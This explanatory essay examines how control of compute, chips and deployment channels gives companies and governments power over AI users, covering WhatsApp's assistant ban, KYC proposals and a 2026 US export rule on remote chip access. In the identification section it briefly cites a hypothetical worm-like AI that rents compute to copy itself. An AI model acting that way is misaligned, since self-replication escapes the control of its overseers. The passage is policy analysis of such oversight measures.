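# How control of AI compute and deployment channels can concentrate power

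## What is controlled and what counts as authority

Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems, supplied mainly by specialised chips in data centres. A deployment channel is a route by which a finished AI model reaches its users, such as a developer interface, a cloud marketplace, an app store or a messaging platform. A few companies and governments control much of both. A gatekeeper is a company or government that can grant or refuse access to compute or a deployment channel, and it can attach rules to the access it grants. Customers may have to report what they are doing, prove who they are or ask permission first, and the organisation that wrote the rule may be on another continent and make no claim to be their government.

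Some people think large technology companies already govern parts of economic life without having a territory. Others answer that states can still overrule any company they choose to. Many people who worry about dangerous uses of AI want tight, central control over compute, while advocates of open access think the concentration itself is the danger. They all use the words "power", "control" and "authority", often to mean different things, so it helps to begin with what a gatekeeper can shut off.

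### One request, traced back to the chip

Suppose a shopkeeper in Lisbon uses WhatsApp to ask a small start-up's AI assistant to draft a letter to a supplier. The assistant sends a draft, but several companies could have prevented it from doing so.

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, is the nearest. In October 2025 it announced a ban on rival assistants, and from 15 January 2026 only its own Meta AI remained on the platform, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition* (2026). OpenAI had counted 50 million people using ChatGPT through WhatsApp, according to *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026). A refusal at this step closes only one route to the assistant, and the shopkeeper can still use it on the start-up's website. Meta relied on that point when it argued that WhatsApp was not a key channel for chatbots. The European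 Commission, the EU's competition regulator, rejected the argument that rivals did not need WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

The start-up did not build the model behind its assistant. Its program sends the shopkeeper's words to a model interface, which lets outside software send questions to the developer's model and receive answers. The developer can cancel the start-up's account, which stops everything the start-up has built on the model, on every platform at once. It can also refuse particular requests without closing the account. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a retailer whose customer-service chatbot refuses reasonable customer questions about cleaning products and BB guns because the model's developer does not accept those topics.

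Many customers reach a model through a cloud marketplace, a catalogue in which a cloud company sells access to its own and other firms' models on one bill. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) reported that companies adapting AI to a particular use depended on hosted models or interfaces, usually provided through a contract with one of the major cloud firms. If a cloud company removes a model from its catalogue, customers can often buy the same model from its developer or a competing cloud company. Removal therefore tends to restrict customers less than a refusal elsewhere in the AI supply chain, unless one cloud company has exclusive rights to the model.

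A compute provider that closes a model developer's account stops the developer from serving its models to users, and from training a successor, until it finds capacity elsewhere. Replacing that capacity takes more than chips, since Vipra and Myers West also count specialised software, cabling, servers and cooling equipment as part of compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run marketplaces as well as data centres, so a single company can often deny a developer access to both. These companies also depend on suppliers. By 2023, Microsoft's annual report listed the availability of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, as a risk, and the company was reportedly rationing access to its own hardware.

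Nvidia designs the chips used in data centres, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. A refusal to supply by any of these companies takes effect slowly, because installed chips keep working and only expansion and replacement stop. Governments also restrict supply at this stage. In 2023 US export controls barred Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips, then its best, in China. Dutch controls also affected equipment that Chinese chipmakers already owned, because ASML needed its government's approval to repair certain machines or supply spare parts for them.

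In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to measure organisations' positions in this chain. They call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. Starting with searches on 36 model developers, they used a language model to extract these relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. TSMC is furthest upstream in their ranking of suppliers. The United States, India, US federal agencies and the US military are near the bottom, as buyers.

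That ranking leaves ASML out of the top six, although TSMC depends on its machines to make advanced chips. The documents presumably contain less information about companies further from the model developers. The ranking also counts only who supplies whom, so it is a poor guide to who can give orders. The US government is one of the most downstream customers in the data, yet it also tells Nvidia where it may sell.

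### Training a model and running one

Training is the computation that turns a large body of data into a model, which is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Inference, or running the model, is the computation that produces each answer. Training is a large one-time expense. Vipra and Myers West estimate that the overall cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was probably more than $100 million, including trial and error. A single answer costs very little, but hundreds of millions of answers can together cost more than the training did.

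A gatekeeper's control depends largely on when it can act. A compute provider may stop a model from being created by refusing the training run, but it can't do so once the run is over. When a model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can refuse, record or charge more for each request, or quietly send it to a different version of the model. Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this kind, in which a company updates the speech-to-text model that transcribes doctors' dictation. The new version is better overall but worse at some medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. A second company's model, which uses the transcripts to predict sepsis, then makes more errors, even though the second company changed nothing and may not know that the first exists.

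Developers who publish a model's weights give up most of this control. Anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can run it without contacting the developer again, and the developer cannot switch off, monitor or replace that copy. The developer can still go to court to enforce its licence, and it can choose not to publish its next model. But whoever holds the copy needs chips to run it. If they rent the chips, the cloud company can close their account, and they then have to move the model to another provider. The largest models need so many chips that a small organisation may have little practical ability to run one.

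### Market power, leverage, authority and sovereignty

Market power is a company's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. Market power alone does not give the company command over its customers. For example, a chip designer with no serious rival can charge high prices and still have no say in what buyers compute with its chips.

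Bargaining leverage is specific to two parties and depends on which of them would suffer more if talks broke down. A seller with plenty of market power can therefore face a customer with plenty of leverage. Microsoft is one of the world's largest cloud companies, but by October 2025 OpenAI had committed to buying another $250 billion of its cloud services, according to a news report that Cen and colleagues collected. A customer that large negotiates its terms, while a small customer such as a dental practice accepts the standard ones.

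Authority, by contrast, works through directives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), most theorists hold that a legitimate authority's directive is a reason to act regardless of its content. An employee, for example, files a report on Friday because the manager asked for it then. Philosophers distinguish de facto authority from legitimate authority. People generally obey a de facto authority's rules because many of them, or at least the officials, think it has the right to make them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* points out that a state can be an effective authority without actually having that right, which is what would make it legitimate. Writers who follow the sociologist Max Weber instead call an authority legitimate if its subjects accept it as legitimate, so two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree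 about whether to use the word.

A cloud company would probably defend its rules by saying that the customer agreed to them, but this defense works better for the original terms than for later changes. David Hume rejected a similar argument about states, that anyone who goes on living in a country tacitly consents to its laws. He compared such a person to someone carried aboard a ship against his will, who can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. Hume thought that staying on board does not amount to accepting the captain's authority. Defenders of tacit consent fairly reply that people often make binding commitments to avoid something terrible, as when they buy health insurance. But the buyer of insurance could read the policy before paying. A customer whose provider rewrites the terms in the third year, when her records are already on its servers, is much closer to Hume's passenger.

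Legal sovereignty is narrower than any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives its core meaning as supreme authority within a territory, and Philpott, in *The Oxford Handbook of the History of Political Philosophy*, stresses that many people hold authority without being sovereign. The Montevideo Convention, formally the Seventh International Conference of American States' *Convention on Rights and Duties of States* (1933), lists four qualifications for a state: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. A cloud company does not qualify, because its customers are not a population and its data centres stand on some state's territory. Lack of recognition would not disqualify it, since under the treaty a state exists whether or not others recognise it. Some scholars argue that a company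 can still govern an activity, such as a market, and call this functional sovereignty, but the legal definition does not settle whether they are right.

### The four-question test

Four questions help to tell these things apart when a gatekeeper makes a rule.

1. Who must comply?
2. What happens to those who refuse?
3. Can they leave at tolerable cost?
4. Can anyone outside overrule the decision?

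A gatekeeper has unilateral authority when people outside its own organisation must comply, refusing would mean losing something important, they cannot leave without an unacceptable loss, and nobody can overrule the gatekeeper. This definition requires less than philosophers' concept of de facto authority because it leaves out what people believe. An administrator who obeys a provider's rule because she has to is still under its authority, even if she thinks the provider has no right to make the rule.

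Switching AI providers takes work as well as money for a new contract. Hopkins and colleagues list retraining and evaluating models, rebuilding engineering workflows and retraining staff, and they think these burdens may deter even well-resourced organisations. How much disruption an organisation can tolerate also depends on its resources. Unlike a bank, a village clinic probably can't keep a second provider on standby.

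The fourth question must take time into account. The European Commission did overrule Meta, but nearly five months after the ban took effect. ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reported on 9 June that the Commission had ordered the company to restore rivals' access. By then Meta had offered access for a fee, which the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, considered so high that rivals remained blocked in practice. The order requires free access until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, and Meta said it would appeal, according to Engadget's *EU orders Meta to stop blocking rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp* (2026). Italy's competition authority had already secured an exemption, as Kirkwood notes, so a shopkeeper in Milan could keep using a rival assistant while the one in Lisbon waited for the Commission to act.

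### A hospital whose provider changes its terms

A hypothetical hospital rents an AI model from a cloud provider to draft discharge letters and flag patients who may be developing sepsis. The provider announces that, in sixty days, it will require every clinician to register by name, keep all queries for a year, and reserve the right to suspend any medical use it considers risky. Providers do change terms for existing customers. Hopkins and colleagues recount that in January 2025 Google built AI features into the business versions of its Workspace office software and raised the price by $2 a month, without letting customers opt out.

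Suppose first that the hospital's current supplier is one of three offering equivalent services. The hospital and its clinicians must comply with the rule if they stay, and the account closes on day sixty if they refuse, but they can switch to another supplier. Switching costs money and takes the IT department some weeks of moving data and testing the new model on old cases, but the sepsis alerts never stop. Nobody outside needs to overrule the provider, because it has made a rule for its own service and the hospital has enough leverage to ask for the old terms back.

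This depends on what "equivalent" means, though. In the competitive market that Hopkins and colleagues imagine, a hospital unhappy with its sepsis model could switch to another and be no better off if both models depend on the same faulty transcription service. Similarly, if three suppliers all resell one developer's model, switching between them doesn't help a buyer when the developer changes the terms.

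Suppose the provider makes the same announcement, but no other company sells a model that can do the job and no open-weight model is good enough. The same people must comply, but refusal now means that the alerts stop on day sixty and nurses go back to checking charts by hand, and may catch some cases later. The provider has market power and the hospital has hardly any leverage, but whether the provider has unilateral authority still depends on the fourth question. If a health regulator or a court can order it within sixty days to keep the old terms running, it does not have unilateral authority. If the only remedy is an ordinary EU competition investigation, which lasts almost four years on average according to a study that Kirkwood cites, the hospital will have signed long before the ruling.

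The provider would have unilateral authority over the hospital even if the new terms were good. Registering clinicians by name could stop staff from looking up their neighbours' records, and the hospital's board might have voted for it unprompted. But the next set of terms could be worse, and the hospital would have to accept those too.

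## How reporting, identification and access rules work

The hospital's provider wanted to keep every query for a year, register clinicians by name and suspend any medical use it considered risky. Other gatekeepers make similar demands. A reporting rule requires someone to tell a gatekeeper or regulator about an AI activity. An identification rule requires customers, owners or AI agents to prove who they are. An access rule sets who may use a service, for what purpose and on what conditions. How intrusive a rule is depends on its details. For example, sending a regulator one total a year is much less intrusive than showing a cloud company your passport.

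### Reporting rules

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set up a reporting rule for frontier models, those that are the most capable available or close to it. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any model they trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), including how they protected its weights and how it did in safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each one. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that carries penalties for companies that don't comply.

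Under such a rule, developers report on themselves, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warned that developers have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing. A compute provider can check some of what they report, because it knows how much capacity it rented to them. The order gave providers this role for foreign customers. It called for US cloud companies to identify those customers and tell the government when one trained a highly capable model.

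The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for cloud companies in January 2024. It had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the order's reporting duties. The customer-identification part of the proposal also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so the revocation left part of its legal basis in place.

Heim and colleagues wanted to go further, and to cover domestic customers too. They describe four roles for a compute provider:

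- A securer protects the models and data on its servers from theft and attack.
- A record keeper stores high-level information, such as how much compute each customer used.
- A verifier checks who customers are and whether what they do matches what they reported.
- An enforcer restricts customers who break the rules, for instance by refusing to run a model that lacks a required licence.

Airlines already do something similar for governments when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. Few customers would object if a provider guarded its servers better. Record keeping and verification are more sensitive because they give the provider information about its customers' business, and enforcement requires the provider to police those customers.

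A provider can estimate how much computation a customer has done without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues write that providers have, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for sixty days, or 2.88 million chip-hours. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, which is common in training, so the customer can't have done more than about 10^25 FLOP at that precision. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they did useful work at 40% of their maximum speed, the total would be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

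Usage patterns help compute providers distinguish training from inference. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy around the clock for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. A chatbot's load rises and falls over the day with demand, and each request needs only a small group of chips. A provider that sees the training pattern can reasonably guess that its customer is building a large model.

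The provider can't tell from this what the model is for. Heim and colleagues say that providers currently need direct access to a customer's code and data to check what kind of data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. They hope that "confidential computing", which would let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, will eventually make this access unnecessary. They also list evasion as an unsolved problem. A customer could presumably make training look like inference by running it at irregular hours or mixing it with other work.

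Many leading developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of compute. This would stop a developer from avoiding the rules by claiming that it isn't a customer, but the company would then be keeping records on itself, which the use of outside providers was meant to prevent.

### Identification rules

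Banks have to know who their customers are, partly to stop money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require the same of companies that rent out compute. At the time, US cloud companies had no duty to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips.

The proposed know-your-customer (KYC) scheme would use a threshold, measured in total operations, intended to cover only frontier developers. Compute providers already bill by the chip-hour and could convert those hours into operations. The government would review the threshold regularly as training became more efficient. For customers above the threshold, providers would verify them, check for fraud, keep records and report any that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. A new office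 in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could require providers to refuse particular customers.

Egan and Heim thought this was better than relying on chip export controls alone. Once a chip has left the country, the seller can't take it back or control how the buyer uses it, while a cloud provider can suspend a customer's account at any time. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds because they thought US companies would lose customers and China would build its own capacity or find it elsewhere.

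They also argued that targeted control of cloud access does not require a trade-off with privacy, because providers already have the usage figures. The point about usage figures is fair, but a KYC scheme also needs identity documents and ownership records, and sends some of them to a government that would not otherwise have them.

Model developers run their own identity checks, which also affect customers who never rent chips. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that use its developer interface. A representative has to show a government-issued identity document before the organisation can use some advanced models, and each document can verify only one organisation every ninety days. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned by firms headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China, regardless of where those companies operate. Developers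 also use such checks to decide who can use models that are good at hacking.

A refusal by one developer is usually less serious than a refusal by a compute provider, because the customer can try another developer. But the customer may lose more privacy to a developer. A developer that serves its own model can often connect a verified name to the text of the requests, while a compute provider mostly sees chip activity.

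AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, make identification harder. Egan and Heim imagine a worm-like model that tries to rent more compute to copy itself. They want providers to verify that whoever opens an account is a legitimate legal entity. This check would stop an agent with no person or company behind it, but not one that uses its owner's account, with or without permission.

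Alan Chan and colleagues suggested in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running instance of an AI system could have its own identifier, linked to information such as whom to contact if it malfunctions. A website could then slow down or refuse an agent that has no identifier. Because someone running an open-weight model could leave the identifier off, the scheme would work only if many websites and cloud companies turned unidentified agents away. The organisations that issue identifiers would then also have control over which agents get access.

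### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that the controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but it did not say whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips, as companies built data centres there to sell computing power into China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New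 Toaster* (2026).

On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule to stop companies from getting round its chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it came into force when the Federal Register published it three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

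The rule applies mainly to the supplier of the chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use this hardware to provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for certain foreign companies. TPP, or total processing performance, combines a chip's operations per second with the bit length of those operations. For licence applications, the aggregate is the sum of every chip's TPP, according to the export regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. The companies concerned are those with a headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

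Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, has rented its H100s to local banks, and a company registered in Singapore asks for 1,000 of them, about 15.8 million in total processing performance (TPP). If the company's parent is in Shenzhen, the data centre needs permission from the US government, even though it already owns the chips and they haven't moved. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers compute used to train models for restricted companies. The data centre would therefore also need permission if the Singapore company were independent but wanted to train a model for a client in Shenzhen. Splitting the order between two sites does not avoid the requirement if they are "linked data centres", networked to share work as a single system.

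The data centre can't protect itself or its suppliers by staying uninformed, because "knowledge" in the export regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable, as Jones Day notes. BIS expects suppliers to obtain records of a foreign data centre's KYC checks, including who directly or indirectly owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre will not give enough information, the supplier has to resolve that "red flag" before it ships. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, saying that a supplier who isn't given enough information is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

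BIS reviews licence applications case by case. Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that depends on buying the next generation of American chips, even if no US court could reach its managers. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or by adding organisations to the Entity List, its list of restricted foreign parties.

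The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts to shoppers and social media users. It does not cover systems that include generative models, and companies that use the exemption have to report to BIS, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). A Chinese retailer can therefore rent a large number of chips abroad to recommend products, but above the threshold it needs a licence to run a sales chatbot.

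A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the transactions are reported, so an American cloud company can build a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. Katten says the recipients must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter must report. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved organisations.

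BIS's power to do all this is disputed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that the agency appears to be regulating a service provided by people outside the US, although it had earlier advised that such a service involved no export. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026).

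BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, which would make many existing contracts violations from the day they began. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with a rule whose announced purpose is to close a gap. BIS has a stronger case for classifying customers by headquarters. In May 2026 it had confirmed that its licence requirement for chip exports depends on where a company is headquartered, regardless of where its subsidiaries operate, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026).

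### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold is easier to judge in chips. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 989 by the bit length of 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

TechCrunch arrived at about 750, according to The Vanguard USA. If those 760 chips train a model at 40% of their maximum speed, they do

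760 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

| Training run | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 1 year |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 10½ years |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and Biden's order used a threshold of 10^26. Under a rule that limits the total performance of the chips, training at 8-bit precision could roughly halve the time needed to reach either threshold. Newer chips would not change that time much, because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance.

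No developer would spend ten years training one model. Finishing a 10^26 FLOP run in ninety days at the same efficiency would take about 32,500 H100s, or roughly 43 times the threshold. BIS could have set the threshold much higher if it had wanted to catch only frontier training runs.

A cluster of 760 chips is more useful for smaller jobs, such as adapting an existing model, running experiments or answering users. As a very rough guide, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word fragment needs about 200 billion operations to produce it. Inference is often less efficient than training, so assuming the chips run at 10% of their maximum speed, the cluster could write around 60 million answers of 500 fragments each day. The threshold therefore seems to be aimed at Chinese companies' commercial use of AI as well as their most advanced research. It may also be low to make it harder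 to assemble a large cluster from small rentals.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let a buyer receive chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year under an exception for low volumes, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, which is more than the new threshold. The two limits are only loosely comparable, because the exception covered chips shipped to a buyer and the new threshold applies to capacity rented to companies from embargoed countries.

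TPP also measures speed rather than total work. A customer with 700 H100s stays below the limit however long it keeps them, and could reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year. Egan and Heim's threshold counts total operations, so it would eventually apply to that customer. It would not apply to a customer that rented 1,000 chips for an afternoon, although the TPP limit could.

Summaries of the rule differ on whether the threshold of 12 million TPP applies to each restricted customer or to all of them combined. Katten describes compute going to "a" restricted company, while Legal 500 describes the total made available to covered "entities". On the second reading, a data centre that rents 40 chips to each of twenty small Chinese customers would need a licence, even though none of them could train a large model.

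### How the rules combine

A gatekeeper can learn from reports how much a customer depends on it. Identification makes it possible to treat that customer differently from the rest, and access rules give the gatekeeper a way to do so.

A cloud company might sell its own AI assistant and also rent compute to a start-up with a rival one. The cloud company can see from usage records that the start-up's traffic has doubled since spring and that all of it seems to run on this cloud. It knows from identity checks who owns the start-up, and perhaps that no large investor could pay for a quick move. Its terms of service let it suspend accounts it considers risky. The usage and ownership information lets it put pressure on a single customer that would struggle to leave. Without that information, it could still raise prices or tighten terms for everyone, but thousands of customers would then complain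 together.

Egan and Heim consider precision one of the main advantages of cloud controls, because a provider can restrict a dangerous customer without harming others. This is better than a blanket ban, but a provider could use the same records and the same ability to cut off access to single out a competitor. The case for these controls therefore depends partly on who checks the provider.

Governments can also combine these rules. Egan and Heim suggest that oversight of compute would give the US leverage to promote AI standards abroad, and they cite a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection, to sell the best American chips only to buyers who accept minimum standards. A January 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register on chip sales to China requires the buyer to screen its customers through "rigorous" KYC procedures that keep unauthorised parties from using the chips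 remotely.

### How the rules fail

The simplest way to avoid a threshold is to split compute across several sites that each stay below it. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected data centres, for a total of 3,500. It would struggle to train one large model across them without linking them, and linking them could trigger the rule, but it could easily run copies of a finished model at all five. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest. This is sensible legal advice, but it may also lead to more data centres that are separate on paper.

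When a customer splits an order among several compute providers, each provider sees only its own part. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to collaborate with one another and with the government, and they ask the government to explain how providers can share information without breaking antitrust law. Collaboration might well catch more evasion, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which compete with many of their customers, would then pool records of who those customers are and how much compute they use.

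Shell companies make ownership checks harder because they exist mainly to hide who is behind them. A director in Singapore can sign the contract while the money and instructions come from elsewhere. BIS tried to address part of this in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. Before that, a listed company could avoid the restrictions by using an unlisted subsidiary. After trade talks with China, BIS suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). Even a 50% rule can miss an owner who holds 40% openly and controls the rest through friends.

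Providers can respond by checking their customers' ownership more closely, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney say that companies must now scrutinise "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the restricted countries. But a cautious provider may refuse a Dutch start-up with one minority investor in Shanghai, even though the start-up has no Chinese parent, because losing one customer costs less than losing its supply of chips.

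Even an accurate check will flag many honest customers when dishonest ones are rare. Suppose 20 of a provider's 10,000 customers are fronts for restricted companies, and its check catches 90% of fronts and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The check will flag 18 fronts and about 200 legitimate customers. If the provider investigates each case properly, most of those 200 will get their accounts back after some delay. If it closes flagged accounts automatically, more than 90% of the accounts it closes will belong to legitimate customers. The supplier or the data centre applies for the licence, so a refused customer may not be a party to the decision.

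Honest customers who pass the checks also lose some privacy. The provider holds their passports, ownership records and usage histories, which a hacker can steal or a government can compel it to hand over. If a nurse at the hospital asks the model about an unusual drug combination, the provider would keep her name with the question for a year, even if nobody ever had a reason to look at it.

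## The view that companies can govern without territory

A company that checks passports, records what people do and shuts out those who break its rules is doing work that most people associate with a government. Some scholars think such a company really does govern its users, wherever they live.

### Three accounts of private rule

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale named this idea functional sovereignty in 2017. His *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty* described enthusiasts who wondered why a city needed housing regulators when Airbnb could use its data to regulate room-letting, and eventually urban planning. Some thought star ratings on a platform like LinkedIn could replace state occupational licences. Pasquale found these hopes alarming. His main example was Amazon, which he saw as making a market for other firms rather than just competing in one, as an ordinary shop does. Amazon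 decides who may sell on its site, sets the terms and settles disputes between buyers and sellers.

Pasquale argued that private parties take up whatever power the state gives up through deregulation, and that people can find it just as oppressive. Economists tend to describe only the reduction in state power. Pasquale quoted Robert Lee Hale, an American lawyer and economist, who thought there was government whenever one person or group could tell others what to do and penalise them for refusing. Hale meant this to cover employers and landlords too, so his definition doesn't show that technology companies are special.

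In his book *Cloud Empires* (2022), the economic sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta tries to explain how the companies came to have this role. In excerpts in *The Great Betrayal* (2023), a post on the Blog of the APA, he recalls that the internet's pioneers expected it to get rid of gatekeepers. Pierre Omidyar, who founded eBay, wanted people to trade on equal terms. But strangers who trade at a distance sometimes cheat each other, so eBay added a feedback system, then fraud protection and a way to settle disputes. Each addition made trading safer and gave eBay more control over the traders.

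LSE's *Book Review* (2022) identifies the book's core claim as that platforms succeeded where many states had faltered, by building institutions for trade across borders. A seller in Nairobi and a buyer in Oslo are unlikely to sue each other over a faulty camera, but either can complain to the platform. A platform's power over its users does not stop at a national border as a state's jurisdiction does. Traders get a real service from private rule, which makes the case for it stronger than a simple complaint about monopoly. Many would probably choose the platform's rules over having none.

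In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical actors with a form of sovereignty over digital space. He pointed to their response after a mob attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. Without being told to by any government, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google stopped serving Parler, a social network popular with his supporters. Parler sued Amazon but failed to get a court order restoring its cloud account, and it stayed offline for about a month.

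But a company can be a geopolitical actor without governing anyone. Oil companies have influenced foreign policy for a century and have never had much control over where motorists drive. Of Bremmer's examples, the only ones that support the view that companies govern are those in which outsiders had to live by a company's decision, as Parler did.

### The argument step by step

The three accounts differ in emphasis, but they share an argument that goes roughly like this:

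1. Some activities now depend on a service that one company controls.
2. That company writes the rules for the activity, settles disputes about them and punishes people who break them.
3. The people who take part cannot practicably leave.
4. They have no vote on the rules, and no outside body corrects a bad decision before it does its damage.

Therefore the company has government-like authority over the activity, whatever country its users live in.

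The view depends mostly on the premise that people cannot practicably leave. A chess club also writes rules, settles disputes and expels members, and non-members have no vote. Nobody calls it a government, because an expelled player can join another club. If the club ran every tournament in the country, expulsion would end a professional's career, and comparing the club to a government would seem more plausible.

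Lehdonvirta thinks platform users are in the professional's position. According to Peking University HSBC Business School's summary of *Cloud Empires* (2022), neither workers nor users can "vote with their feet", because in most cases there is no other platform. Marketplaces are hard to leave because sellers want to be where the buyers are, and vice versa. A seller who leaves Amazon for a better-run site with lower fees loses most of her customers.

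This reasoning applies less well to AI models. A model that flags sepsis works equally well whether or not other hospitals use it, so a competitor with few customers can still be a good substitute. A messaging platform is more like Amazon because people use it to reach others on it, so the argument should be more convincing for deployment channels such as WhatsApp. Six decisions from 2025 and 2026 provide a rough test of this prediction.

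### Two coding tools and their suppliers

Windsurf and Cursor are programs for writing code with help from AI. Both offered models from several companies, some of which also sold their own coding tools.

In the spring of 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice. He said Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of compute and preferred to keep it for long-term customers.

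Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that host Claude, ended free users' direct access to Claude and offered a discount on Google's Gemini. Users could also connect their own Anthropic accounts. Windsurf could complain to Anthropic, but it had no obvious outside body to turn to within five days. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf then fell through. The start-up Cognition bought Windsurf in July and announced that Claude was available again.

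Anthropic stopped supplying Claude to Windsurf, which seemed about to join a competitor, OpenAI. This was hard on Windsurf, but it is an odd example of government because Anthropic gave Windsurf no order that it could obey. Other start-ups may still have inferred a rule that they could lose access to Claude if they sold themselves to OpenAI.

Cursor had much longer to prepare. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor and proposed a cutoff of 12 November. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), the 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided for. OpenAI would not supply Cursor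 with new models in the meantime.

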